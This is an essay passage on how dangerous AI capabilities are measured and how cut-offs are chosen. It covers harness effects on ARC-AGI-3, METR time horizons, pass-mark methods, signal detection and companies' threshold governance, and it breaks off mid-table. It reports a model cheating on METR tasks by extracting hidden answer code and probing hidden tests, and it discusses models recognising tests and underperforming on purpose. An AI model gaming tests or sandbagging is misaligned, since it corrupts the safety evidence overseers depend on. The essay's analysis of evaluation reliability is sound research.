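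The two scores came from different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and manages what the model can remember. In the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, preserved the model's private reasoning between moves and condensed long histories to fit in its memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for every level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

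| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little, which a simple scale of ability would not predict.

ARC Prize considers both harnesses valid because they measure different things. The standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions. The Provider Adapter tests how well a model performs with the memory features its developer built for it. The second measurement is usually the relevant one for a safety decision, because OpenAI sells these features as part of its ordinary service and someone misusing the model could have them too.

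If a test of a dangerous capability behaved like this and had a cut-off of 80%, a developer that used only the standard harness would see 62.7% and conclude that the model was safely below. To allow for the 37 points that the better harness adds, the developer would have to act at 43%. If it had tested at low effort, the gap would be 82 points, and the guard band would cover the whole scale below the cut-off. The developer could not know how wide to make the band without trying the better harness, and once it had that result it would not need the band.

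Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out the mismatch and admits that TNW had made the same comparison.

OpenAI had already shown how much Sol's score could depend on the settings. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out each game afresh. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

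This is a case of uneven elicitation, in which some testers get much more out of a model than others. OpenAI investigated the low score because it seemed odd that Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics and could finish commercial video games, was so bad at simple puzzles. On a test of dangerous capabilities, a low score is good news for the developer, so a company may be less inclined to check whether a bad setting caused it, even if nobody intends to cheat.

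### Eleven hours, or 71, or more than 270

METR's time horizon is probably the best attempt at a proper unit for AI capability. METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. It then estimates the task length, in human working time, at which the model has a 50% chance of success. An hour means the same for every model, and unlike a percentage, the scale has no ceiling.

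METR (2026) got three very different results for GPT-5.6 Sol because Sol kept cheating. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating than it had in any other public model tested with the same harness.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate passed 270 hours. When it discarded the cheating attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (about five and a half years of full-time work).

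Suppose a framework had set its threshold at 160 hours, or four working weeks. If cheating counted as failure, the entire interval would fall below the threshold, and the developer could rule the capability out. If it counted as success, the estimate would be well above the threshold. If the attempts that involved cheating were discarded, the interval would cover almost every possibility, and the developer couldn't tell whether the model had crossed the threshold. The same runs could therefore support any of three decisions, depending on how cheating was scored.

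METR could not determine which rule is right by doing more runs. A stolen answer is a failure if METR wants to measure whether Sol can do long programming jobs as instructed, but it looks more like a success if METR wants to measure whether Sol can get past obstacles that people put in its way. JCGM 106 would treat these as two quantities, each needing its own measurement.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, relying on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That judgement seems reasonable, but the time horizon contributed little to it. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had given a much tighter estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The uncertainty had grown as the models approached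 the limits of METR's tasks.

In *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, Bova (2025) found that doubling the time a task takes a person roughly doubles the cost of running a model on it. He then simulated testers who save money by leaving out the hardest tasks, and compared two ways of detecting when a model crosses a threshold, set at a time horizon of about 290 hours. The first, which he considers close to normal practice, was a score that gives more weight to harder tasks. With a reduced budget, it detected the crossing late or never. The second was METR's method, which fits a curve to successes and failures at different task lengths. It detected the crossing at about the right time even after large budget cuts.

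The simulation probably favours METR's method, since Bova's simulated models succeed and fail along the same kind of curve that the method fits. Sol is a harsher test, because METR lost all its data on several long tasks when it discarded the cheating attempts, much as Bova's testers do when they save money. This loss produced the interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

Even a precise time horizon doesn't show how sharply a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, which Bova notes varies considerably between models. Two models might both complete ten-hour tasks half the time, while only one occasionally manages a hundred-hour task. An attacker who can keep trying may care more about that occasional success than about the 50% figure.

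### Full marks, and marks against what

Tests outside biology have saturated too. At Astra's launch, OpenAI announced that the model had reached the ceiling of three tests, scoring 98% on the research-level mathematics problems of FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. A saturated test can still show that a model has passed a cut-off on it, but not by how much, or whether the next model is more dangerous.

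A thermometer also works only within a limited range, since mercury freezes in severe cold and glass melts in a furnace. Scientists extended the temperature scale by building other instruments and comparing them with the old ones in the range where both worked. New AI tests rarely extend an old scale in this way. ARC-AGI-3 requires players to explore a game and discover its goal, which the two earlier ARC tests did not require, so a score of 30% on it doesn't correspond to any score on the earlier tests.

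Human performance often serves as the reference standard, but it depends on who is tested and how they are scored. People can solve all the ARC-AGI-3 games, according to ARC Prize, yet OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%, because the score also depends on how few moves a player needs. In Anthropic's uplift trial, the reference was a control group of at most ten people. A metrologist would want a better reference, perhaps a model already known to be barely capable of causing the harm. Nobody has such a model, and it would be wrong to establish one by letting people try to cause the harm with it.

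Unlike the things gauges measure, a model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in real use.

### A good count of the wrong thing

Training compute has a natural unit, and the developer can work out the total from its own records of which chips it used and for how long. But the total is only a loose guide to danger. Epoch AI, a research group that follows trends in AI, found that OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model. A compute threshold between the two would have caught the weaker model and let the stronger one through. (Epoch had to say "probably" because OpenAI does not publish the totals. Outsiders can only estimate a quantity that the developer can count.)

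Astra's results show the same thing without relying on estimates. All twelve scores in the table come from one trained model, so they share the same training compute, yet they range from 17.5% to 99.9%. Developers can make a model more useful after its main training by giving it better tools, a better memory or more time to think, but a count of training operations doesn't include these improvements.

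Developers therefore have one precise measurement that is a weak indicator of danger and several vague ones that are better indicators. A burst test avoids this trade-off because it measures the pressure at which the metal fails, which is very close to the harm the limit is meant to prevent.

### How examiners choose a pass mark

AI tests resemble exams more than they resemble gauges. An examiner also has to decide which score on a set of questions means "competent". *Setting Passing Scores* (Cizek, 1996), a training module for people who make this decision, describes several ways to choose. The most widely used is the Angoff method, named after the American testing specialist William Angoff.

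For each question on the test, every judge on a panel imagines a group of people who are only just competent and estimates what share of them would answer correctly. The average of a judge's estimates over all the questions is that judge's pass mark, and the average of the judges' pass marks is the panel's. Often the judges then see one another's estimates and make new ones.

In Cizek's worked example, 13 judges rate ten questions. Their average ratings range from 57% to 82% in the first round and from 63% to 79% in the second, when the panel's average is 73.8%. That equals 7.38 questions out of ten, so the pass mark is rounded up to eight. The judges' agreement does not show that eight is correct, because they may have influenced one another.

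In 1978 the education researcher Gene Glass argued that all such standards were arbitrary, a case he had set out in an earlier version, *Standards and Criteria* (1976). One of his complaints was that a percentage means little unless you know how hard the questions are. In New Jersey tests, seventh-grade pupils averaged 86% on addition problems when the numbers were written one above the other, but only 46% when they were side by side. Under a rule that pupils must get 80% right, the same class would count as competent or incompetent depending on the layout. Anthropic's cut-off of 80% on 33 weapons questions has the same weakness, although comparing the model with experts on the same questions helps.

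Glass's best evidence was an experiment in which eight judges set a pass mark for one professional exam by two methods. In the Ebel method, judges sort the questions by relevance and difficulty and estimate how a barely competent person would do on each kind. In the Nedelsky method, they cross out the wrong answers that such a person would reject and assume a random guess among the rest. The Ebel method gave a pass mark of 69%, and the Nedelsky method gave 46%. Glass estimated that about 7% of candidates would pass at the higher mark and 63% at the lower. These percentages are rough because he had to assume a plausible spread of scores, but the two pass marks came directly from the judges.

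Glass also thought that "minimal competence" might not exist as a point on a scale. He compared it to the "minimal lethal dose" that toxicologists had once hoped to find for each poison, a dose that would kill nearly every animal of a species when a slightly smaller one would kill none. But the share of animals that die rises gradually with the dose. Dangerous capability may rise gradually too, in which case a threshold would not mark a sudden change, as the pressure at which a container bursts does.

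James Popham and others replied to Glass that a standard can rest on judgement without being capricious. In *Cut scores and democracy*, Dorn writes that Popham and the philosopher Michael Scriven also defended arbitrary pass marks because they could be used to improve education, though Dorn wasn't sure this summary was quite fair to them. Cizek gave up the idea that there is a true pass mark to discover. He compared setting a standard to due process in law, where what matters is that qualified people follow a rational procedure and explain what they did.

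The Nedelsky method's scale probably explains part of the gap between 46% and 69%. A judge can give a question a 50% or a 100% chance of a correct answer but nothing in between, and judges rarely choose 100%, which would lower the pass mark. Some methods are therefore worse than others, and researchers can find out why. In 1993 a panel of the US National Academy of Education called the Angoff method "fundamentally flawed" for setting national achievement levels, partly because judges struggled to keep a borderline student in mind. Cizek expected people to keep using it anyway.

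An AI developer could borrow the Angoff method by asking experts how often a barely dangerous model would succeed at each task in a test. This would at least record where the cut-off came from. But nobody has experience with models known to be barely dangerous, as examiners do with barely competent students. Another of Cizek's methods compares the scores of people known to be competent with those of people known not to be, but developers have no such groups of models.

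The defence that an arbitrary standard can still do good is more useful to AI developers. A rough cut-off may be worth having, even if the number is hard to justify, if it prompts a company to test more carefully or add safeguards early. The defence is much weaker when the company uses the same number as a reason not to add safeguards.

### Who chose 490 kilopascals

Glass's objection combines two separate questions. One is whether the test measures the quantity well, and the other is whether anything besides human preference determines the limit.

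Someone has to choose physical limits, just as someone has to choose AI thresholds. The pressure at which a container bursts is a physical property, but someone had to decide that customers needed 490 kilopascals rather than 450 or 550. OIML calls such choices "business or policy decisions" and leaves them out of the guide. People also have to choose speed limits and limits on exposure to pollutants. Koessler and colleagues add that even the type of criterion a regulator uses can reflect an ethical viewpoint, which people rarely make explicit. For example, American oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter risk limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons, because somebody decided that vulnerable people deserved more protection.

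It would be unfair to dismiss capability thresholds because they involve value judgements. They differ from pressure requirements because capability is harder to measure reliably, which also makes the value judgements harder to see. If a manufacturer lowers its pressure requirement from 490 to 470 kilopascals, any customer can see that the containers may now be weaker, and by how much. When an AI developer changes the harness, the reasoning effort or the rule for counting cheating, the change looks like a technical detail, but the evidence from Astra and Sol suggests that any of these changes could decide whether a model crosses the threshold. Similar choices affect estimates of how much AI speeds up research, and people at the same company can disagree about those estimates.

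Developers could make these choices more visible without solving the measurement problem. They could fix the harness, the computing budget and the scoring rules before they test a model, and publish the results under several set-ups, as ARC Prize did. Professional guidelines for exams already call for more disclosure than most AI developers provide, including the reasons for a pass mark, the qualifications of the people who set it, and the measurement error near that mark.

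## How the costs of false alarms and misses fix a cut-off

One way to justify a cut-off is to show that any other would cost more. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics used in medicine, weather forecasting and fraud detection, explains how to find the cut-off with the lowest cost. The calculation requires the ranges of scores for safe and dangerous cases, the base rate (the share of all cases that are dangerous) and the costs of a false alarm and a miss.

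Suppose dangerous AI models score higher on a test than safe ones on average, but the two ranges overlap. No cut-off can then sort every model correctly. Lowering it within the overlap reduces misses but increases false alarms.

Now take all the models that get a particular score. If the developer applies safeguards to them, the safe ones are false alarms. If it doesn't, the dangerous ones are misses. It should apply the safeguards if the misses would cost more in total. With p as the base rate, that means it should act when:

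p × chance that a dangerous model gets this score × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × chance that a safe model gets this score × cost of a false alarm

The likelihood ratio is the first of those two chances divided by the second, or how many times likelier a dangerous model is than a safe one to get the score. Rearranging the inequality gives the rule for the cut-off:

likelihood ratio > [(1 − p) × cost of a false alarm] ÷ [p × cost of a miss]

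Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, derive the same condition for medical tests. They measure each cost as a difference, so the cost of a miss is the extra harm from missing a case rather than catching it. This cost is small if the disease has no effective treatment. Likewise, the cost of missing a dangerous AI model is small if the developer's safeguards would barely reduce the harm from it. The developer would then need a stronger measure, such as not releasing the model.

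### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Safe models score 50 on average and dangerous ones 70, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. One model in ten is dangerous. A miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm when the costs to everyone are counted. Counting only the developer's own costs would give a different cut-off.

The right-hand side of the rule is (0.9 × 1) ÷ (0.1 × 100), or 0.09. The developer should therefore apply safeguards even at scores that a safe model is about eleven times likelier to get than a dangerous one. For these two curves, the likelihood ratio is 1 at a score of 60, halfway between the averages, and the best cut-off is:

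60 + 5 × ln(0.09) ≈ 48

This cut-off is slightly below the average score of safe models. About 58% of safe models trigger a false alarm, and the developer misses about 1.4% of dangerous ones.

Out of 1,000 models, 900 would be safe and 100 dangerous. The cut-off of 48 would produce about 523 false alarms and between one and two misses. Although more than five out of six alarms would be false, raising the cut-off to 60 would increase the total cost. It would prevent 380 false alarms but add 14 or 15 misses. If the cost of one false alarm is the unit, the change would save 380 units and add about 1,450.

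The false alarms are worth accepting because each costs much less than a miss. If a false alarm cost ten times as much, perhaps because the only available measure was to halt the project, the best cut-off would be between 59 and 60. The right cut-off therefore depends on the measure it triggers, since a score high enough to justify extra filters might not justify a halt.

The rule can also take the form of a probability. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) would have a manufacturer approve an item only if its chance of failure is no higher than:

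cost of a false rejection ÷ (cost of a false acceptance + cost of a false rejection)

If a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, the cut-off is a 1 in 101 chance that the model is dangerous. A developer that accepted this ratio should apply safeguards to any model above that cut-off, which is about 1%. The paper describes guard bands as an implicit approximation to the same rule.

### How much depends on the base rate

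If the test and the costs stay the same but dangerous models become rarer, the best cut-off rises quickly.

| Dangerous models | Best cut-off | Safe models that trigger a false alarm | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 37 | 90% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 10 | 48 | 58% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 60 | 16% | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 71.5 | 1.6% | 56% |

In the last row, the best policy misses more than half of the dangerous models, even though each miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm. Dangerous models are so rare that catching more of them would cause too many false alarms.

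Kaivanto and Steel find the same effect in a calculation about tuberculosis. For both populations they consider, they use the same test, which is fairly poor at telling sick people from healthy ones, and treat a missed case as 400 times as bad as a false alarm. At the prevalence they assume for the United States, 5 cases per 10,000 people, the best cut-off gives false alarms for 1.6% of healthy people and catches only 14% of cases. In the Zambian province of Lusaka, where 87 people per 10,000 had the disease, the best cut-off gives false alarms for 78% of healthy people and catches 96% of cases.

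The ratio of 400 came from a 1971 study of a physician's own attitudes to diagnostic errors. The benefits of a correct diagnosis included the physician's self-esteem, reputation and professional fee, as well as its value to the patient and to society. Kaivanto and Steel ask whether a medical cut-off should reflect the costs to the patient, the doctor, the hospital, the insurer or the health system. The formula works with any of these, so a cut-off that is optimal for whoever supplied the costs can be bad for everyone else.

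The formula also works in reverse, to find how much worse a miss must be than a false alarm to justify a cut-off someone has already chosen. Suppose the developer in the invented example adopted the 5% false-alarm rate that many sciences use by convention. The cut-off would be about 66, and the developer would miss 36% of dangerous models. With one model in ten dangerous, that cut-off is optimal only if a miss is about two and a half times as bad as a false alarm. Kaivanto and Steel don't claim that such a calculation reveals anyone's motives, since people often choose cut-offs out of habit. But it lets outsiders ask a company that uses the cut-off whether it accepts that ratio.

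### What a better test would gain

The developer could also improve the test. In the next table, only the standard deviation changes; the average scores, base rate and costs are the same as in the invented example. The last column shows the total cost of errors for 1,000 models, again using the cost of one false alarm as the unit.

| Standard deviation | Best cut-off | False alarms | Misses | Cost of errors |
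|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 97% | 0.2% | 893 |
| 10 | 48 | 58% | 1.4% | 660 |
| 5 | 57 | 8% | 0.5% | 119 |

Applying safeguards to every model without testing would cost 900, so the noisiest test saves almost nothing. The most precise test reduces the cost by almost 90%. It also makes the cut-off easier to choose, because both the developer and the public are better off than with the original test.

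Between the first row and the second, the test improves but the miss rate rises. Kaivanto and Steel show that this is normal when a very poor test gets better. With almost no information, it is safest to treat nearly everything as dangerous. Once the scores carry some information, it becomes worth clearing some models, a few of which will be dangerous.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same rule to AI releases. (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Kaur considers a regulator who thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe and treats an unsafe release as 100 times as bad as a delay. If an unsafe model gives a harmful reply to 1 prompt in 100 and a safe model does so half as often, the regulator should allow release only after 915 prompts in a row without a harmful reply. If the unsafe model's rate is 1 in 10,000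 and the safe model's is still half that, the number rises to 92,097.

Sending more prompts is an inefficient way to reach that standard. Kaur imagines a skilled red-team campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. Three independent campaigns without success would be enough to justify release. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last reply, has run only one trial. If the campaign also succeeded against 90% of safe models, its failure would not help distinguish safe models from unsafe ones, so judging a test requires knowing its success rate against both.

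These campaign success rates are illustrative. To measure the real ones, a laboratory would need at least a reference model that it knows has the capability. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the capability in them.

### When to wait for more evidence

The cut-off can be so low that almost any score exceeds it, or so high that almost none does. Kaivanto (2025) uses this fact in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* to determine when a regulator should act before the evidence is available.

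Kaivanto adopts a weak version of the precautionary principle, from the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Industry groups in Europe have promoted an innovation principle as a counterweight to precaution. Under its weak form, regulators should count the benefits that society loses when they wrongly block a new technology. Kaivanto argues that the two weak principles are compatible because each draws attention to the cost of a different type of error.

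Kaivanto's model uses the ratio from the cut-off rule, the expected cost of false alarms divided by the expected cost of misses. When the ratio is very small, the best cut-off is so low that the regulator can expect any test result to exceed it. The regulator should then intervene without waiting for the result, which Kaivanto calls a red light. When the ratio is very large, the regulator should give a green light, also without waiting. In the middle range, the result could change the decision, so the best policy is to wait and monitor.

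The edges of the middle range depend on how well the test separates harmful cases from harmless ones, and on how large a chance of a surprising result the regulator will tolerate. If the regulator in the invented example tolerates a 1% chance that the score will fall on the unexpected side of the cut-off, a red light is right only if a miss costs at least 6,400 times as much as a false alarm. A ratio of 100 is therefore well inside the waiting range. With the noisier test, whose standard deviation is 20, the red zone starts at a ratio of only about 150.

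Weak evidence is generally a poor argument for waiting. A bad test's result is less likely to be worth waiting for, so waiting is the best choice in a narrower range of cases. If the test can't distinguish the two groups at all, the decision depends entirely on which error has the higher expected cost. Kaivanto thinks this helps explain polarisation over AI, because people who distrust the science fall back on their own view of the costs. Some conclude that AI development should stop, while others want all restrictions removed.

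While a regulator waits, it can limit the damage from a mistake by limiting the scale on which the technology is used. Kaivanto's example is the regulatory sandbox, which lets companies try out a product under supervision for a limited time and on a limited scale. He thinks sandboxes suit particular uses of AI but not general-purpose models, because their possible uses are too varied for anyone to list the costs of the two errors. Capability thresholds avoid part of this problem because each concerns one kind of danger. A developer could estimate the costs of a missed bioweapons capability without knowing everything else the model might do. But Kaivanto also expects opposing interest groups to dispute the costs and the other parameters, and they can do so even when a threshold covers a single danger.

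### Can scientists leave the costs to someone else?

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether people who assess evidence should consider the consequences of being wrong. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the classic version of the argument that they must, known as the argument from inductive risk. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists who accept or reject one have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand much more evidence that a drug contained no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles had no defects.

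He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists, who built the first atomic bomb, had needed to be that it would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction. He asked whether they had settled on a probability and, if so, why they chose that one rather than a higher one. He thought it possible that nobody had considered the question in this form.

Ruling out a dangerous capability in an AI model involves the same judgement, because nobody can say the evidence is "strong enough" without some view of how bad a miss would be.

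The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). As Kaivanto and Steel summarise the reply, scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is, given the evidence, and leave the decision to others rather than accept or reject the hypothesis themselves. In AI testing, evaluators would report, say, a 3% chance that a model has the dangerous capability, and an authority would require safeguards if that chance was above its limit. The limit would be about 1% if the authority considered a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm, so it would require safeguards for this model, but at 20 times as bad the limit would be nearly 5% and it would not.

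Rudner had anticipated this objection. He argued that anyone who reports a probability of 3% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 3%, and so has decided that the evidence for that number is good enough. He was right, but this may not weaken the objection much, because an evaluator can give a range instead of a single number. The philosopher Gregor Betz has argued that scientists can avoid value judgements if they state their uncertainties thoroughly. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics found faults in Rudner's argument, but concludes that, for practical reasons, science advisers still have to make value judgements.

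A stronger argument against Jeffrey comes from the philosopher Heather Douglas, whose work Kaivanto and Steel also discuss. She extended inductive risk to the choices scientists make while producing the evidence, such as whether to classify a tissue sample as malignant. METR faced such a choice when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks and the result depended on how the cheating was scored. Evaluators can't calculate a single probability from those runs until someone picks a scoring rule, and the choice of rule makes either a false alarm or a miss more likely.

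Jeffrey's division of labour is useful even if nobody can carry it out perfectly, because it would let outsiders see whether they disagree with a developer about the evidence or about the costs of false alarms and misses. When OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, outsiders could not tell from those words alone how likely OpenAI thought the capability was, or what likelihood it would have considered low enough.

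### Where the model strains for AI

According to Kaivanto and Steel, doctors obtain the two score distributions for a disease by testing a representative sample of people and establishing who really has it, sometimes by dissection after death. AI developers have no comparable sample. Each developer releases only a few major models a year, and these are not independent cases because they build on earlier models.

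The base rate is no easier to estimate. Kaur calls the rates of harm for biological, chemical and nuclear dangers "contested and largely unmeasured". The base rate probably changes with each generation of models, so even a good estimate would soon be out of date.

In the invented example, underestimating the base rate costs more than overestimating it. If one model in ten is dangerous but the developer assumes one in a hundred, it sets the cut-off at 60, and its errors cost about 1,060 units more per 1,000 models than they need to. If one in a hundred is dangerous but the developer assumes one in ten, the extra cost is about 270 units. So when a miss costs far more than a false alarm, a developer that can't decide between two estimates of the base rate should lean towards the higher one.

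The method is also hard to apply when the loss from a miss is very large. In the example, each tenfold increase in the cost of a miss lowers the cut-off by 11.5 points, so a cost ratio of 1,000 would put the cut-off at about 36 and trigger safeguards for 91% of safe models. Someone who regarded a catastrophe as infinitely bad would apply safeguards whatever the score, so testing would be pointless. The method also minimises average cost, which makes more sense for a hospital that makes the same decision thousands of times than for a society that might not recover from one miss.

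The cost of a miss may not be constant either. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025), which deals with financial and engineering risks, argues that the effective cost often rises as the event becomes rarer. If it rises in exact proportion, it nearly cancels the effect of rarity on the cut-off. In the example, the best cut-off would stay at about 48 even if only one model in 1,000 were dangerous, instead of rising to 71.5. It is unclear whether this holds for AI, but the possibility makes rarity a less convincing reason for a high cut-off.

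Dividing models into safe and dangerous is a simplification. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) measured how often 11 models showed risky behaviour as the threshold for counting it became stricter. The rates fell smoothly, with no clear gap between safe and unsafe models. The study measured behaviour, not dangerous skills, but if skills also vary continuously, missing a model just above the threshold will do much less harm than missing one far above it. A single figure for the harm from a miss would hide that difference.

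Models can also change between tests, or between the test and actual use. A developer may give a model better tools after testing it, or the model may recognise a test and deliberately underperform. If, for either reason, dangerous models averaged 60 on the test instead of 70 while the cut-off stayed at 48, the developer would miss about 11% of them instead of 1.4%. The scores of the models it cleared might not reveal the change. Kaur points out that a reference model doesn't solve this problem, because it may show its full abilities on a test where the model under examination hides them.

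## Who writes, revises and applies thresholds inside the companies

Someone has to judge how much worse a miss would be than a false alarm, even if nobody writes the ratio down. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone they choose makes the final judgement. Anthropic and Google DeepMind involve more people, but most of them work for the company or sit on its board.

### OpenAI's advisory group and its one decision-maker

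OpenAI's staff write a threat model for each danger, describing how AI could lead to severe harm, and base the capability thresholds on it. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from several departments, reviews and approves the threat models. Before a release, staff run automated tests with cut-offs set in advance and report the results to the group. The group can then decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies. If the group decides that the model has crossed a threshold, it also judges whether the planned safeguards are good enough.

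The cut-offs guide the group but don't bind it. If every score is below its cut-off, the group may recommend no further action. If a score is above, the group weighs it against everything else it knows. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its May 2026 document on its legal duties, explains that some tests can help rule a capability out, but that a high score on them doesn't prove the model has it. This is true of many tests, and it means the group can settle the question when scores are low but still has room to argue when one is high.

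The advisory group can only make recommendations. OpenAI gives all final decisions to its "leadership", which it defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. This person decides whether to release a model, accepts whatever risk remains and provides the resources for safeguards, so one executive is responsible for both the product and its safety. The same executive appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who has the last word within the group. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster".

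A single decision-maker can act quickly in an emergency and can't blame a committee afterwards. OpenAI promises to document the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, so there should be a record when the chief executive overrules it. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation on capability levels, with some limits for very sensitive information. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review the chief executive's decisions, and the board can reverse them. But a release doesn't require the board's approval, so the board has to step in if it wants to reverse a decision.

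It is less clear who does the everyday work of assessing these risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists. OpenAI's governance framework from May lists a Head of Preparedness among the people who can propose changes to it.

### Two officers and a trust at Anthropic

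Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, staff compiled a report on a model's capabilities, with recommendations. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of putting the policy into practice, then decided whether the model was safely below the threshold and settled any questions about its release. Before going ahead, they had to share the decision and the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The same two people proposed changes to the policy, and the board approved them after consulting the Trust. Requiring two people to approve a release gives some protection against rushing it, though both were deciding on release and safety together.

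When Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust, it described an independent body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company, who would elect a majority of the board within four years (*Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a 2023 forum post). One commenter on the post argued that because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, the board could fire the chief executive for the public good and win in court, even if this badly hurt shareholders. The commenter still doubted that the Trust would be a meaningful check in practice.

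Since February 2026 Anthropic has published Risk Reports on its models every three to six months, and the Trust has gained a more direct role in reviewing them. If a decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk, meaning how much a model adds to the danger that already exists, the board and the Trust must both approve it, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research institute that studies AI governance. In April, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the Trust has not yet requested a review. These new powers apply to the reports on models, and none lets the Trust block a change to a threshold's wording.

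### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind has published less about individual roles. In its February 2025 framework, the company named three internal councils, two at Google DeepMind and one at Google, as examples of bodies that might review and approve the response plan after an alert. It did not specify which council would decide in a particular case or who could overrule it, so an outsider would find it hard to tell who had made a decision. The company also said it aimed to inform governments if a model reached a critical level and posed a serious, unmitigated risk to the public.

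### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic published four versions of its policy in the first 29 months, then five more between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The largest change came in version 3.0, the first of those five. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would have had to pause training more powerful models if its safety procedures could not keep up. Version 3.0 dropped both that pledge and the plan to define a cyber threshold later.

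Anthropic also divided its measures into those it plans to take regardless of what other companies do and those it recommends to the whole industry. GovAI points out that Anthropic had previously committed to some of the recommended measures on its own. In April, after questions from readers, the company clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Any company is free to do that, but the old pledge was useful because it told outsiders when Anthropic would have to pause.

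Anthropic explained its reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the post that announced the change. It had found thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Studies like that take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

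Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would prompt governments and other companies to act, but this mostly didn't happen. A single company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards Anthropic had planned for the highest levels. RAND considers the security needed to stop the most capable state attackers "currently not possible", and expects it would require help from national security agencies.

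Anthropic could have defined the safeguards for those levels so loosely that it was sure to comply, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Dropping a promise openly is better than keeping it on paper and expecting to break it. In the same post, however, Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing it to build better filters for dangerous biology questions, because it could not meet its own standard without them. This suggests that binding requirements worked, at least when the company could meet them.

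Anthropic has replaced some commitments with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding goals on which it publicly grades itself. About five weeks after publishing the first roadmap, it reported that it had met two of the goals. One was to launch a set of ambitious research projects on information security, which is much easier than making them succeed. Anthropic then replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

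### From "significantly help" to "functionally substitute"

Anthropic's Risk Report of 14 August 2026 uses new wording for the company's higher weapons threshold, which covers novel biological and chemical weapons. The new wording took effect on 26 May, in version 3.3 of the company's policy. Anthropic said it made the change to "better track the threat model of concern".

ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, compares the old and new definitions. (CB-2 is Anthropic's label for the threshold.)

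| | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | "Significantly help" an attacker | "Functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise |
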